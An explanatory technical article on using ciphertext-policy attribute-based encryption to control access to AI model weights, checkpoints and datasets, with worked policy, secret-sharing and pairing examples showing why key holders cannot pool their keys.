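# Ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption for controlling access to model weights, checkpoints and datasets

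## What policy-based encryption does and what it would protect

Ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption (CP-ABE) is a form of public-key encryption in which the person who encrypts a file also writes the rule for who may decrypt it. The rule refers to readers' attributes, such as job role or clearance level, so it does not need to list names. Each reader holds a secret key made for their attributes, and the key decrypts the file only if those attributes satisfy the rule.

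A laboratory that trains AI models could use policy-based encryption to protect its checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through training. When the laboratory saves a checkpoint to shared storage, backup jobs copy the file, evaluation machines download it, and a cloud provider may replicate it across several sites. Many people and machines can therefore obtain the file, but the laboratory wants only some of them to be able to read it.

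A model artifact is any file worth protecting in AI development, such as a checkpoint, a dataset or the final weights (the numbers that a model has learned by the end of training). The case for protecting weights is the clearest. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids these costs. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The case for protecting datasets is more mixed, because developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, and encrypting a copy of data that others also hold achieves little. Encryption cannot protect know-how. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), techniques and design knowledge are spread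 across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas weights form a single digital artifact that developers can secure.

### Threats to a stored file

RAND counted 38 distinct ways of stealing model weights, from phishing to armed break-ins. Encrypting the stored file helps with only some of them.

The most straightforward threat it would protect against is theft by an outsider who breaks into the storage system or finds a copy in a less protected place. RAND treats stray copies as a separate attack route because they can undo otherwise comprehensive security. It cites a 2023 incident in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. If the files in such a store were encrypted and the keys were kept elsewhere, anyone who found the files would be unable to read them.

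A storage provider can also fail or be compromised. *Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data* (Goyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2006) describes the weakness of the usual arrangement, in which a trusted server stores the data unencrypted and its software decides who gets it. Anyone who takes over the server, or who works there and wants to sell the contents, has access to all the data. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007) adds that replication increases the risk, because an attacker might compromise any of the sites that hold a copy.

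The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and encryption stops only some of them. A storage administrator who can copy every file but holds no suitable key is in the same position as an outside thief. Encryption does not stop an evaluator whose job is to run the checkpoint, because the evaluator needs a key that decrypts it.

That evaluator is an example of the threat that encryption at rest does not stop, which is copying after lawful decryption. Once an authorised person or machine has decrypted the weights, they are ordinary data that neither the original policy nor any later change to it can control. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) separates misuse of a lawfully obtained copy from theft of a model, largely because the two call for different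 defences. Watermarks, hidden marks in a model that identify its owner, can help prove misuse, but only after the owner knows of it or suspects it. RAND recommends two preventive measures, neither of which CP-ABE replaces. One is to let staff work with the weights only through software interfaces that make copying difficult. The other is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it. RAND judged this promising in mid-2024 but not yet ready for production.

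CP-ABE can combine encryption with role-based access control, which organisations usually run separately. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, lists encrypting weights at rest and in transit as one control and restricting access by role as another. A server ordinarily enforces the roles, but with CP-ABE the encryption itself enforces them, so the restriction applies to every copy of the encrypted file.

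### Data keys and the trouble with long recipient lists

Any such system relies mostly on two older kinds of encryption. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast enough for the weights of frontier models, which run to terabytes, but every reader needs the key, and somebody has to deliver it safely. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The owner publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps the other private for decrypting. This is much slower, so it suits short messages.

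Practical systems combine the two. The laboratory picks a random symmetric key, called the data key, and encrypts the checkpoint with it once. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long, separately under the public key of each person who should have access. Each recipient unwraps the data key with their private key, then decrypts the checkpoint with the data key.

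This works well for a short, stable list of recipients, and there is little reason to use a more complex scheme. It becomes harder to manage as the numbers of recipients and files grow and as recipients change. If 200 staff and 50 machines may read each of 1,000 checkpoints, there are 250,000 wrapped keys. At 300 bytes each, they take up only 75 megabytes, but keeping them correct is difficult. An automated job that saves a checkpoint needs an accurate list of 250 public keys. When a new evaluator joins, someone who can already open all 1,000 checkpoints has to unwrap each data key and wrap it again for the new evaluator.

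In *Overview and Considerations of Access Control Based on Attribute Encryption*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Hu (2023) says a main reason for interest in attribute-based methods is that they need fewer keys. When each user has a separate key, Hu explains, the amount of key material to distribute grows with the number of users, and keys have to change whenever policies or attributes do. Under attribute-based encryption, the amount grows with the number of attributes instead. A policy that mentions three attributes produces a ciphertext of the same size whether five or five hundred people satisfy it.

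Sharing one private key among all the members of a group shortens the list of recipients, but rules that combine several properties then require a group for every combination. Five roles, three clearance levels and ten projects make 150 groups. It is also hard to revoke one member's access without replacing the key for everyone else.

The usefulness of CP-ABE depends on how many people should have access. The experts in RAND's study disagreed sharply about this. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless authorised access is cut to roughly the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A laboratory that follows the stricter view for its final weights could wrap the data key separately for each person instead of using CP-ABE. The argument for CP-ABE is stronger for intermediate checkpoints and internal datasets, which need to be available to larger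 groups whose membership changes more often.

### A checkpoint and four people

Consider a single checkpoint that the laboratory wants evaluators with high clearance to be able to read. It also wants a custodian, who looks after stored artifacts, to be able to recover the file at any time. The access policy, meaning the formula over attributes that states who may decrypt, is:

(role: evaluator AND clearance: high) OR role: custodian

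An attribute is a label and a value, such as "clearance: high", that somebody has certified for a key holder. Four people work near this checkpoint.

| Person | Certified attributes | Can decrypt alone? |
|---|---|---|
| High-clearance evaluator | role: evaluator, clearance: high | Yes, through the first branch |
| Low-clearance evaluator | role: evaluator, clearance: low | No, the clearance is too low |
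| High-clearance engineer | role: engineer, clearance: high | No, the role does not match |
| Custodian | role: custodian | Yes, through the second branch |

An attribute-based scheme must have collusion resistance, meaning that holders who each fail the policy cannot decrypt by combining their keys. Ordinary public-key encryption with one key pair for each attribute lacks this property. Everyone with high clearance would receive the "clearance: high" private key, every evaluator would receive the "role: evaluator" key, and opening the first branch would take both. The low-clearance evaluator has one of these keys and the high-clearance engineer has the other, so together they could read a checkpoint that neither of them may read. Sahai and Waters considered this design in *Fuzzy Identity-Based Encryption* and rejected it for this reason.

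Sometimes an organisation wants pooling. Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley each proposed, divides a secret among n people so that any t of them can recover it together, while fewer than t learn nothing about it. Shamir's version uses a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each person its value at a different nonzero point. For a 2-of-3 split of the secret 7, working modulo 11, the polynomial could be the line q(x) = 7 + 3x, with shares q(1) = 10, q(2) = 2 and q(3) = 5. Any two shares determine the line, and hence q(0) = 7, while a single share is consistent with every possible secret.

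Goyal and colleagues note that secret sharing requires the parties to cooperate, whereas attribute-based encryption forbids them to. The custodian in the example acts alone. If the laboratory wanted two custodians to approve every recovery, it would need a quorum, a rule that at least t of n named people must act together. An OR in a CP-ABE policy does not provide one. CP-ABE does use secret sharing internally to turn the policy into numbers, but the attributes of a single holder take the place of the cooperating parties.

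### Attribute-based encryption and its two forms

Attribute-based encryption is public-key encryption that uses a set of attributes and a policy over attributes in place of a named recipient. In one form, the policy is attached to the ciphertext and the attributes to the reader's secret key, and in the other form this is reversed. In both, the key decrypts the ciphertext if and only if the attributes satisfy the policy.

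In key-policy attribute-based encryption, the ciphertext carries attributes that describe the data, and the reader's key carries the policy. A laboratory might label a file "run: 7, stage: pretraining" and issue an engineer a key for the policy "run: 7 AND stage: pretraining". Goyal and colleagues had audit logs in mind, where an analyst might need all the entries from a certain range of dates and a certain part of the network, and no others.

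CP-ABE reverses this arrangement. The policy sits in the ciphertext, and the attributes in the reader's key describe the reader. In the key-policy form, as Bethencourt and colleagues stress, the person encrypting controls access only through the choice of labels and must otherwise trust whoever issues the keys to give them to the right people. In the ciphertext-policy form, the person encrypting decides who can read each file. That suits the checkpoint, because the team that trained the model is likely to know first that a particular snapshot is unusually sensitive. The ciphertext-policy form is also closer to the role-based permissions that most organisations already use.

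A CP-ABE scheme consists of four algorithms:

- Setup takes a security parameter, which fixes the strength of the scheme, and produces public parameters and a master secret key. The key authority, the party responsible for issuing keys, runs it once. It publishes the parameters and guards the master secret key.
- KeyGen takes the master secret key and a set of attributes and produces an attribute key for one holder. The high-clearance evaluator receives a single key for {role: evaluator, clearance: high}, and not one key for each attribute.
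- Encrypt takes the public parameters, a message and an access policy, and produces a ciphertext that includes the policy.
- Decrypt takes the public parameters, a ciphertext and an attribute key. It returns the message if the attributes in the key satisfy the policy, and fails otherwise.

For a checkpoint, the message is the data key. The laboratory encrypts the checkpoint symmetrically with the data key, encrypts that key under the policy, and stores the small second ciphertext, called the key header, alongside the large one. Encrypt uses only public information, so the job that saves the checkpoint needs no secret except the fresh data key, no list of staff and no connection to the key authority. Decrypt does not need the authority either. An evaluator who joins next month and receives a suitable attribute key can open this checkpoint and every earlier one with a matching policy, without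 any change to the stored files. Removing access when someone leaves is harder, because the key they already hold keeps working until the laboratory acts to stop it.

In the basic scheme, anyone who has the ciphertext can read the policy, so a thief who cannot decrypt a checkpoint can still learn that evaluators and custodians have access to it. Whoever has the master secret key can make a key for any set of attributes, and can therefore decrypt everything.

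### Where the idea came from

Attribute-based encryption grew out of identity-based encryption, in which a sender encrypts to a string such as an email address without first looking up a public key for it. In a paper released in April 2004 and revised for Eurocrypt 2005, Sahai and Waters proposed treating an identity as a set of attributes. A key could decrypt a ciphertext if their sets had at least d attributes in common. The idea was largely motivated by biometrics, because two scans of the same iris never match perfectly and a scheme that uses the iris as an identity has to tolerate a few mismatches. Sahai and Waters also described a second use, which they called attribute-based encryption. In their example, the head of a computer science department encrypts a document to the systems faculty on a hiring committee and leaves it on a storage server that nobody needs to trust. In June 2004,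 Juels and Szydlo used the same name in *Attribute-Based Encryption* for a separate design, also based on identity-based encryption, though theirs did not resist collusion.

Counting matches cannot express the checkpoint's policy. With its three attributes, a threshold of one would admit every evaluator, and a threshold of two would shut out the custodian. Goyal and colleagues removed this limit in 2006 by building policies as trees of AND, OR and threshold gates, and they placed these policies in users' keys. They named the reverse arrangement, ciphertext-policy encryption, in a footnote but did not construct it.

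Bethencourt and colleagues gave the first construction and a working implementation in 2007. In their opening example, an FBI official encrypts a memo about a bribery case for anti-corruption agents in Knoxville or San Francisco, very senior managers, and one named consultant. The official knows what sort of person should see the memo but may not know who all those people are. Moving the policy into the ciphertext broke the existing defence against collusion. Earlier schemes had split a secret according to the policy in each user's key, with fresh randomness for every user, so that pieces from two keys could not be combined. A CP-ABE key contains no policy to split, so Bethencourt and colleagues had to find another way to tie each person's attributes to that person alone.

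## Writing the policy and turning it into shares

Before encrypting anything under a policy, the laboratory lists the attributes it needs, decides who certifies each one, writes the formula, tests it against the people and machines that hold keys, and converts it to a matrix of numbers. Software does the conversion. The other steps take human judgement, and a mistake in any of them can lock out the right people or admit the wrong ones without producing an error message.

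### Listing the attributes and who certifies them

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other organisations' websites, uses CP-ABE to control which of its data centres can use each customer's private key. *Portunus* (Ladd, Verma et al., 2023) describes the system. The system's attributes, such as "country: Japan", have the same form as those in the checkpoint example.

A laboratory should start with a fixed list of labels and permitted values. The running policy needs two labels, role and clearance. The list matters because many CP-ABE schemes accept any string as an attribute and treat "clearance: High" and "clearance: high" as unrelated. Encrypting under the misspelt version succeeds even though nobody has a key for it.

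The choice of scheme can restrict which attributes a key holds. Cloudflare's scheme allows each label only one value per key, so in Ladd and colleagues' example, no key can contain both "group: fiddlers" and "group: percussionists". A laboratory where some custodians are also evaluators would run into this limit, because both are values of "role". It could use a separate label instead, such as "custodian: yes".

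Somebody also has to know whether each label is true of a given person or machine. At Cloudflare, the key authority issues keys using a database that maps each machine's cryptographic identity to its attributes. In a laboratory, the security office might certify clearance while team leaders certify roles.

Some policies involve more than one organisation. Lewko and Waters, in *Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption*, give the example of medical data that a person can read only if a medical organisation has certified them as a doctor and a clinical trial has certified them as a researcher. They suggest treating an attribute as the certifier's public key joined to a string, so that two organisations using the same word still create different attributes. If an outside testing company certifies its own evaluators, the laboratory needs some distinction like this, or the company's "role: evaluator"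 could open files meant only for the laboratory's staff.

### Writing the formula

AND requires every condition it joins, and OR requires at least one. When a formula uses both, the placement of brackets can change who gets access. The running policy is (role: evaluator AND clearance: high) OR role: custodian. If it were role: evaluator AND (clearance: high OR role: custodian), the custodian would lose access, because the custodian is not an evaluator.

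A threshold gate requires at least k of n conditions to be met. AND is a threshold gate with k = n, and OR is one with k = 1. Bethencourt and colleagues include a policy that admits business staff who meet at least two of three conditions: executive level five or higher, membership of the audit group, and membership of the strategy team. One person's key must meet at least two of these conditions by itself, so the gate differs from a quorum, which would require two people to approve.

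### Numbers as bits

Some policies need to compare numbers. A laboratory with clearance levels numbered 0 to 7 might want to admit everyone at level 3 or above. The basic scheme can only check whether a key contains a particular attribute. The policy could list every acceptable level, but this is impractical for dates and other large ranges.

Bethencourt and colleagues write the number in binary and turn each bit into an attribute. Level 5 is 101 in binary, so its holder receives "clearance: 1\*\*", "clearance: \*0\*" and "clearance: \*\*1", where an asterisk marks a position that the attribute leaves open. A three-bit number is at least 3 if its first bit is 1, or if its other two bits are both 1. The policy is therefore:

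clearance: 1\*\* OR (clearance: \*1\* AND clearance: \*\*1)

Level 5 (101) passes because its first bit is 1. Level 3 (011) passes because its other two bits are both 1. Level 2 (010) fails because only one of those two bits is 1.

The same method works for any "at least" comparison. The software goes through the bits of the limit from left to right. Where the limit has a 0, a 1 in the holder's number is enough by itself, so the software writes OR before the rest of the formula. Where the limit has a 1, the holder's number must have a 1 there too, so the software writes AND. Zeros at the end of the limit need no condition. "Less than" works in a similar way with zeros in place of ones. For four-bit numbers, Bethencourt and colleagues express a < 11 as:

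a: 0\*\*\* OR (a: \*0\*\* AND (a: \*\*0\* OR a: \*\*\*0))

Comparing an n-bit number with a constant takes at most n gates. Each number becomes n attributes, which makes the key and the ciphertext larger.

A key must never contain the bits of two different numbers under the same label. Suppose the authority promotes someone from level 1 (001) to level 2 (010) and puts both levels in one key. The key contains "clearance: \*1\*" from level 2 and "clearance: \*\*1" from level 1, so it passes the test for level 3 (011), a level the holder never reached. A scheme that allows only one value per label prevents this if each bit position has its own label.

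### Two meanings of NOT

Policies built from AND, OR and threshold gates are monotone. *PriSrv+* (2026), a paper on private wireless service discovery, gives the standard definition: if a set of attributes satisfies the policy, so does every set that contains it. Gaining an attribute therefore never removes access. NOT conflicts with this because gaining the excluded attribute should remove access. A key holder could also get around the exclusion by not using the part of the key for that attribute.

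As a workaround, Bethencourt and colleagues suggest creating a separate attribute for the absence of each ordinary one. The authority then certifies "not a contractor" in the same way as "evaluator". This doubles the number of attributes, and they call it inefficient.

Other schemes support NOT directly. The software first moves every NOT down to a single attribute, using De Morgan's laws: NOT (X AND Y) becomes (NOT X) OR (NOT Y), and NOT (X OR Y) becomes (NOT X) AND (NOT Y). What NOT then means depends on the scheme. Ladd and colleagues distinguish two meanings:

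- "country: not Japan" means that the key has a country label and its value is something other than Japan.
- "not country: Japan" means that the key lacks the attribute "country: Japan". A key with no country label at all passes.

Ladd and colleagues trace the "lacks this attribute" meaning to *Attribute Based Encryption with Non Monotonic Access Structures*, and they say many schemes use it. This meaning causes trouble when an organisation introduces a new label. Suppose the laboratory has been issuing keys with only role and clearance. It now adds the label "employer", with the values "staff" and "contractor", and wants to encrypt a dataset for evaluators who are not contractors.

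| Evaluator's key | Employer label in the key | employer: not contractor | not employer: contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key, staff member | staff | Passes | Passes |
| New key, contractor | contractor | Fails | Fails |
| Old key, staff member | none | Fails | Passes |
| Old key, contractor | none | Fails | Passes |

The old keys contain no information about who employs their holders, so a policy about employers cannot distinguish staff evaluators from the contractor. Under "employer: not contractor", both fail until the authority issues replacement keys, and the staff evaluators will complain. If the policy is instead "not employer: contractor", both pass and nobody has a reason to complain. Giving the contractor a new key does not fix this, because the old one still works.

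Cloudflare chose the meaning that requires the key to have the label. Its scheme enforces this with the same geometry as Shamir's secret sharing. The value in the policy gives one point on a line, and the value in the key gives another. The holder can recover the share only if the values differ, because matching values give the same point and it takes two points to determine the line.

A laboratory can often avoid NOT by requiring "employer: staff" instead of "employer: not contractor". Old keys fail this condition too, and it works in any CP-ABE scheme. If the laboratory later adds a third kind of employer, such as "visitor", the "staff" policy would exclude visitors, while the "not contractor" policy would admit them.

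### Testing the policy against real holders

The laboratory knows which attributes it has certified, so it can evaluate the formula for every holder before encrypting. Cloudflare keeps a table of which data centres satisfy each policy and uses it to forward requests to a site that can handle them. A laboratory could produce a similar table as a test and compare it with a separate list of who should have access. For the policy in the running example, the table should contain only the high-clearance evaluator and the custodian.

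An empty table means that the policy is too narrow, perhaps because it contains a misspelt value or a contradiction. For example, no ordinary key can satisfy "role: evaluator AND role: custodian" if the scheme allows only one value per label. The encryption would still succeed, and if the laboratory then deleted the original file, only the holder of the master secret key could recover it.

A table with a single name is also risky, because that person may leave or lose the key. Cloudflare requires at least two large data centres to be able to decrypt each customer's key, because a website becomes unreachable if every permitted data centre is offline. The laboratory could refuse to encrypt unless at least two current key holders satisfy the policy. It could also encrypt a short test message under the policy and ask one of them to open it, which would reveal any mismatch between the records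 and the keys people have.

The table may also contain too many names. The policy in the running example does not mention a project, so it admits high-clearance evaluators from every project in the laboratory. Rewriting the formula cannot fix this if evaluators on run 7 and run 8 have identical attributes. A monotone policy also cannot exclude someone who has all the attributes of a person it admits, even if they have others as well. Software can check for this by comparing each person on the intended list with each person off it. If it finds such a pair, the laboratory needs a finer attribute, such as "project: 7", and new keys that include it. People who work on several projects may need a separate label for each project, because of the limit on values per label.

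Some policies admit the right people but reveal sensitive information. The basic scheme, like Cloudflare's, leaves the policy readable, and the reader's software uses it to choose which parts of the key to apply. In Bethencourt and colleagues' FBI example, anyone who obtained the encrypted memo would learn the consultant's name. A policy on a checkpoint could similarly reveal the codename of an unannounced project, or help an attacker choose which staff to target with phishing emails.

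Before encryption, someone outside the project can check the policy for sensitive details by reading it as if it were public, and software can search it for codenames and staff names. Replacing the names with arbitrary codes helps, but files that share a code are still visibly related. Hashing the attributes adds little, because an attacker can hash likely guesses such as "role: evaluator" and look for a match. Lewko and Waters mention a separate family of schemes, called anonymous or predicate encryption, that can hide the policy as well as the data.

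Testing a policy against a list of key holders will not show whether it relies on attributes that a key cannot prove. A key records what somebody certified when the authority issued it. Hu lists decrypting without evaluating permissions as a main feature of attribute-based encryption, but this also means that nothing checks the circumstances at decryption. An evaluator whose key carries the attribute "purpose: safety testing" can use it to open the checkpoint for any other purpose.

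Bethencourt and colleagues propose handling time similarly, by putting an expiry date in each key as a number. A file encrypted on date Y then opens only if the key expires on or after Y. Decryption compares these two stored dates and does not check the current date, so a key that expired in June cannot open a file encrypted in July, but in December it can still open one encrypted in May.

The laboratory can look for these attributes when it first draws up its list, by asking of each label whether its correct value could change between two uses of the same key. If so, it can mark the label as needing a live check and have the policy software reject any formula that uses it. A server that checks each request before releasing a key may be able to enforce the condition instead.

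### From formula to matrix

Encryption works with numbers, so the software must turn the formula into a rule for splitting a secret into shares. The secret is a random number that helps hide the data key. The usual method is linear secret sharing, in which every share is a weighted sum of the secret and some random numbers.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p. A policy becomes a matrix A with m rows and n columns, together with a labelling ρ that assigns an attribute to each row. To share a secret s, the software chooses random numbers r₂, …, rₙ and forms the vector v = (s, r₂, …, rₙ). The share for row i is the product of that row with v:

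λᵢ = Aᵢ · v = Aᵢ,₁s + Aᵢ,₂r₂ + … + Aᵢ,ₙrₙ

A set of attributes satisfies the policy if the rows with those labels can be combined to give the target vector (1, 0, …, 0). This means that there are coefficients ωᵢ for which the sum of ωᵢAᵢ over those rows equals the target. The same coefficients recover the secret from the shares:

Σ ωᵢλᵢ = (Σ ωᵢAᵢ) · v = (1, 0, …, 0) · v = s

The coefficients depend only on the matrix, so anyone who can read the policy can calculate them. If the rows cannot produce the target, their shares reveal nothing about the secret. In that case, there is a vector u whose first entry is 1 and whose product with each of those rows is 0. Adding any nonzero multiple of u to v changes the secret but leaves those shares unchanged, so every possible secret is consistent with them.

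Ladd and colleagues credit Lewko and Waters with an efficient way to build the matrix from a formula of ANDs and ORs. *A Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Signcryption Scheme with Efficient Revocation* (2019) sets out the steps:

1. Draw the formula as a tree in which each gate has two branches and each leaf is an attribute. Label the top gate with the vector (1), and set a counter c to 1.
2. At an OR gate with label v, give both branches the label v and leave c unchanged.
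3. At an AND gate with label v, add zeros to the end of v, if necessary, until its length is c. Label one branch with v followed by 1, and the other with c zeros followed by −1. Then increase c by 1.
4. When every leaf has a label, add zeros to the end of the shorter ones until all have length c. These labels are the rows of the matrix.

Each branch of an OR has the same label as the gate, so either branch is enough to recover that label. The labels on the two branches of an AND add up to the gate's label followed by a zero, so recovering the gate's label takes both. Each AND also gets a new column, and therefore its own random number.

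The same paper works through W AND (X OR (Y AND Z)). The rows are (1, 1, 0) for W, (0, −1, 0) for X, (0, −1, 1) for Y and (0, 0, −1) for Z. With the secret 65 and the random numbers 3 and 4, the shares are 68, −3, 1 and −4. W and X together give 68 − 3 = 65, and W, Y and Z give 68 + 1 − 4 = 65. With this method the coefficients are always 1, so recovering the secret takes only addition.

The conversion produces one row each time an attribute appears in the formula. Every row makes the key header larger, so it helps to keep the formula compact. For example, rewriting (A AND B) OR (A AND C) as the equivalent A AND (B OR C) reduces the number of rows from four to three.

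Threshold gates can be particularly wasteful if the software has to rewrite them as ANDs and ORs. "2 of (A, B, C)" becomes (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C), which needs six rows. Methods that handle thresholds directly need only three: (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). Multiplying these by (7, 3) modulo 11 gives 10, 2 and 5, the same shares as in the earlier example of Shamir's scheme.

### The checkpoint's policy in numbers

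The top gate of the running policy is an OR labeled (1). Its two branches, the AND gate and "role: custodian", both receive the same label. The AND gate then gives (1, 1) to "role: evaluator" and (0, −1) to "clearance: high", and the counter rises to 2. Finally, the custodian's label is padded with a zero to become (1, 0).

If the modulus is 17, the secret is 7 and the random value is 4, then v = (7, 4). A real scheme uses a prime modulus dozens of digits long.

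| Attribute | Row | Calculation | Share modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| role: evaluator | (1, 1) | 7 + 4 | 11 |
| clearance: high | (0, −1) | −4 | 13 |
| role: custodian | (1, 0) | 7 | 7 |

The high-clearance evaluator can use the first two rows, which add up to the target vector, (1, 0). Their shares add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The custodian's row is the target vector, so the custodian's share is the secret.

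The evaluator row is not enough alone. Any multiple of (1, 1) has two equal entries, so it can never equal (1, 0). The row's share, 11, is the sum of the secret and an unknown random value, and for every possible secret there is a random value that makes the sum 11. The clearance row fails too, because any multiple of (0, −1) begins with 0. Someone holding only its share, 13, can work out that the random value is 4 but learns nothing about the secret.

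This arithmetic does not depend on who holds the shares. If the low-clearance evaluator had 11 and the high-clearance engineer had 13, they could add the two numbers and recover the secret. The ciphertext therefore cannot contain the shares in the clear, and the encryption has to stop two people from recovering the secret by combining parts of their keys.

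## Encryption, decryption and why holders cannot pool their keys

CP-ABE protects the shares by putting them in exponents. Instead of the share 11, the ciphertext contains g^11, where g is a public value. In practice the exponents are random and dozens of digits long, so nobody can feasibly recover them from the powers. The holder therefore has to combine the shares without seeing them, using an operation called a pairing.

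### Pairings

The calculations take place in a cyclic group of prime order p, a set of p elements that are all powers of a single element g, the generator. Multiplying two elements adds their exponents, so g^3 · g^4 = g^7, and the exponents wrap around at p, just as the shares do. In practice the elements are points on an elliptic curve. Finding x from g and g^x is the discrete logarithm problem. In a well-chosen group, no known algorithm solves it efficiently on an ordinary computer.

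Anyone who has g^a and g^b can multiply them to get g^(a+b), but has no efficient way to get g^(ab). A pairing, written e, goes part of the way. It takes two elements of the group and produces an element of a second group, following one rule:

e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab)

For example, e(g^3, g^4) and e(g^2, g^6) both equal e(g, g)^12. The exponents multiply even if the person computing the pairing does not know them. This works only once, because the result lies in the second group and cannot be paired again. The rule also implies that e(u · v, w) = e(u, w) · e(v, w), so the holder can pair each factor of a product separately and multiply the results.

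Ladd and colleagues explain why attribute-based encryption needs a pairing. In older public-key schemes such as ElGamal, the secret key is an ordinary integer, and the holder decrypts by raising part of the ciphertext to that power. The holder can safely know the integer because it unlocks only their own messages. The holder of an attribute key, however, might take it apart and combine the pieces with those of someone else's key, so the numbers inside it must stay hidden even from the holder. A pairing lets the holder use these numbers without knowing them.

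### A complete scheme

*Outsourcing the Decryption of ABE Ciphertexts*, by Green, Hohenberger and Waters, restates a scheme that Waters published in 2011. Without the outsourcing feature, the scheme works as follows.

During setup, the key authority picks two random numbers, α and a. It keeps g^α as the master secret key and publishes g, g^a, e(g, g)^α and a hash function H. H maps any attribute, such as "clearance: high", to an element of the group. Anyone can compute that element, but nobody knows which power of g it is.

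**KeyGen.** For each holder, the authority picks a new random number t. The attribute key contains:

- K = g^(α + at)
- L = g^t
- Kₓ = H(x)^t for each attribute x that the holder has

**Encrypt.** The laboratory picks a random secret s and uses the policy's matrix to split it into shares λᵢ. To encrypt a message m, it publishes the policy together with:

- C = m · e(g, g)^(αs)
- C′ = g^s
- Cᵢ = g^(aλᵢ) · H(x)^(−rᵢ) and Dᵢ = g^(rᵢ) for each row i, where x is the row's attribute and rᵢ is a new random number

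The factor e(g, g)^(αs) masks the message. The laboratory computes it by raising the public value e(g, g)^α to the power s. A reader sees g^s but not s, so they need a key to recover the mask. The holder of the master secret key can compute the mask as e(g^α, g^s) without satisfying the policy.

The number a protects the master secret key, g^α. If K were g^(α + t), any holder could divide it by L = g^t to get g^α. Because K includes a, the holder would instead have to divide by g^(at), which they cannot compute from g^a and g^t.

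The numbers rᵢ tie each share to its attribute. If a row contained only g^(aλᵢ), any key holder could pair it with L and use the share, whatever their attributes. The factor H(x)^(−rᵢ) masks the share, and removing it requires the matching key component, H(x)^t.

The message has to be an element of the second group, and a 32-byte data key isn't one. Green and colleagues avoid this in their implementation by leaving out C and hashing the mask to produce a symmetric key. A laboratory could use that key as the data key or to encrypt the data key.

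### Decrypting the checkpoint

The policy for the checkpoint has already been converted into shares modulo 17. The secret is s = 7, and the shares are 11 for "role: evaluator", 13 for "clearance: high" and 7 for "role: custodian". Suppose that a = 3 and that the authority picked t = 2 for the high-clearance evaluator. The evaluator's key then contains:

- K = g^(α + 6)
- L = g^2
- H(role: evaluator)^2
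- H(clearance: high)^2

The ciphertext includes C′ = g^7. Multiplying the first two shares by a gives 33 and 39, which are 16 and 5 modulo 17, so the two rows that the evaluator needs are:

- C₁ = g^16 · H(role: evaluator)^(−r₁), with D₁ = g^(r₁)
- C₂ = g^5 · H(clearance: high)^(−r₂), with D₂ = g^(r₂)

The evaluator's software works only with these elements. The exponents appear below to show why the calculation succeeds.

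1. Pair C′ with K. The result is e(g, g)^(7α + 42), or e(g, g)^(7α + 8) modulo 17. This is the mask, e(g, g)^(7α), multiplied by an unwanted factor, e(g, g)^8.
2. Pair C₁ with L to get e(g, g)^32 · e(H(role: evaluator), g)^(−2r₁). Pair D₁ with the evaluator component of the key to get e(H(role: evaluator), g)^(2r₁). Multiplying the two results cancels the hash terms and leaves e(g, g)^32, which is e(g, g)^15.
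3. Do the same for the clearance row, which gives e(g, g)^10.
4. Multiply the results for the two rows. This gives e(g, g)^25, which is e(g, g)^8, the unwanted factor from step 1.
5. Divide the result of step 1 by this factor to get the mask, then divide C by the mask to get the message.

In general, step 1 produces the exponent αs + ast, and each row produces aλᵢt. Combining the row exponents with the coefficients that recover s from the shares gives ast. The software therefore recovers s only in the exponent, multiplied by a and t, without revealing s itself.

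For the custodian, a single row produces the unwanted factor directly.

### What happens if everyone has the same t

If the authority had used t = 2 for everyone, all holders of an attribute would have the same key component for it, which would bring back the weakness of using one key pair per attribute. The low-clearance evaluator would have K, L and H(role: evaluator)^2, and would need only H(clearance: high)^2 from the engineer to follow the same five steps. A larger group could pool its components and open any file whose policy its members' combined attributes satisfied.

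Bethencourt and colleagues point out that a single attacker who obtains a few keys, for example by breaking into two laptops, could carry out the same attack even if no employees collude.

### How a personal t prevents pooling

The scheme prevents holders from pooling their keys by giving every key its own value of t. Suppose the low-clearance evaluator has t = 4 and the engineer has t = 12. The table shows the exponent of e(g, g) that each person can calculate from each row, and the exponent they need to cancel.

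| Person | t | Evaluator row | Clearance row | Exponent to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-clearance evaluator | 2 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Low-clearance evaluator | 4 | 13 | Cannot calculate | 16 |
| High-clearance engineer | 12 | Cannot calculate | 9 | 14 |

The high-clearance evaluator's two results add up to 25, which is 8 modulo 17, as required. If the other two people combine their results, they get 13 + 9 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17 and does not cancel 16 or 14.

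The engineer and the low-clearance evaluator could try to convert the engineer's result into the one the evaluator is missing. The engineer's result has exponent 9 and the missing one has exponent 3, so raising the engineer's result to the power 6 would work, because 9 × 6 = 54, which is 3 modulo 17. The number 6 is the ratio of their two t values, 4/12, modulo 17. They could find it by trial in an example this small, but in a real scheme they would have to compute it from values like g^4 and g^12, which is a discrete logarithm problem.

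Sending the key component itself does not work either. If the low-clearance evaluator uses their own L with the engineer's clearance component, the hash terms have exponents −4r₂ and 12r₂, which no longer cancel and leave a factor of e(H(clearance: high), g)^(8r₂). To remove it, the pair would need H(clearance: high)^8, which they could calculate only if they knew the difference between their t values or already had the missing component.

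The two holders can combine their keys into a new key with a different t by raising the matching parts to suitable powers and multiplying them. But they can make a working component only for an attribute they both have. They have no attributes in common, so the new key has no attributes.

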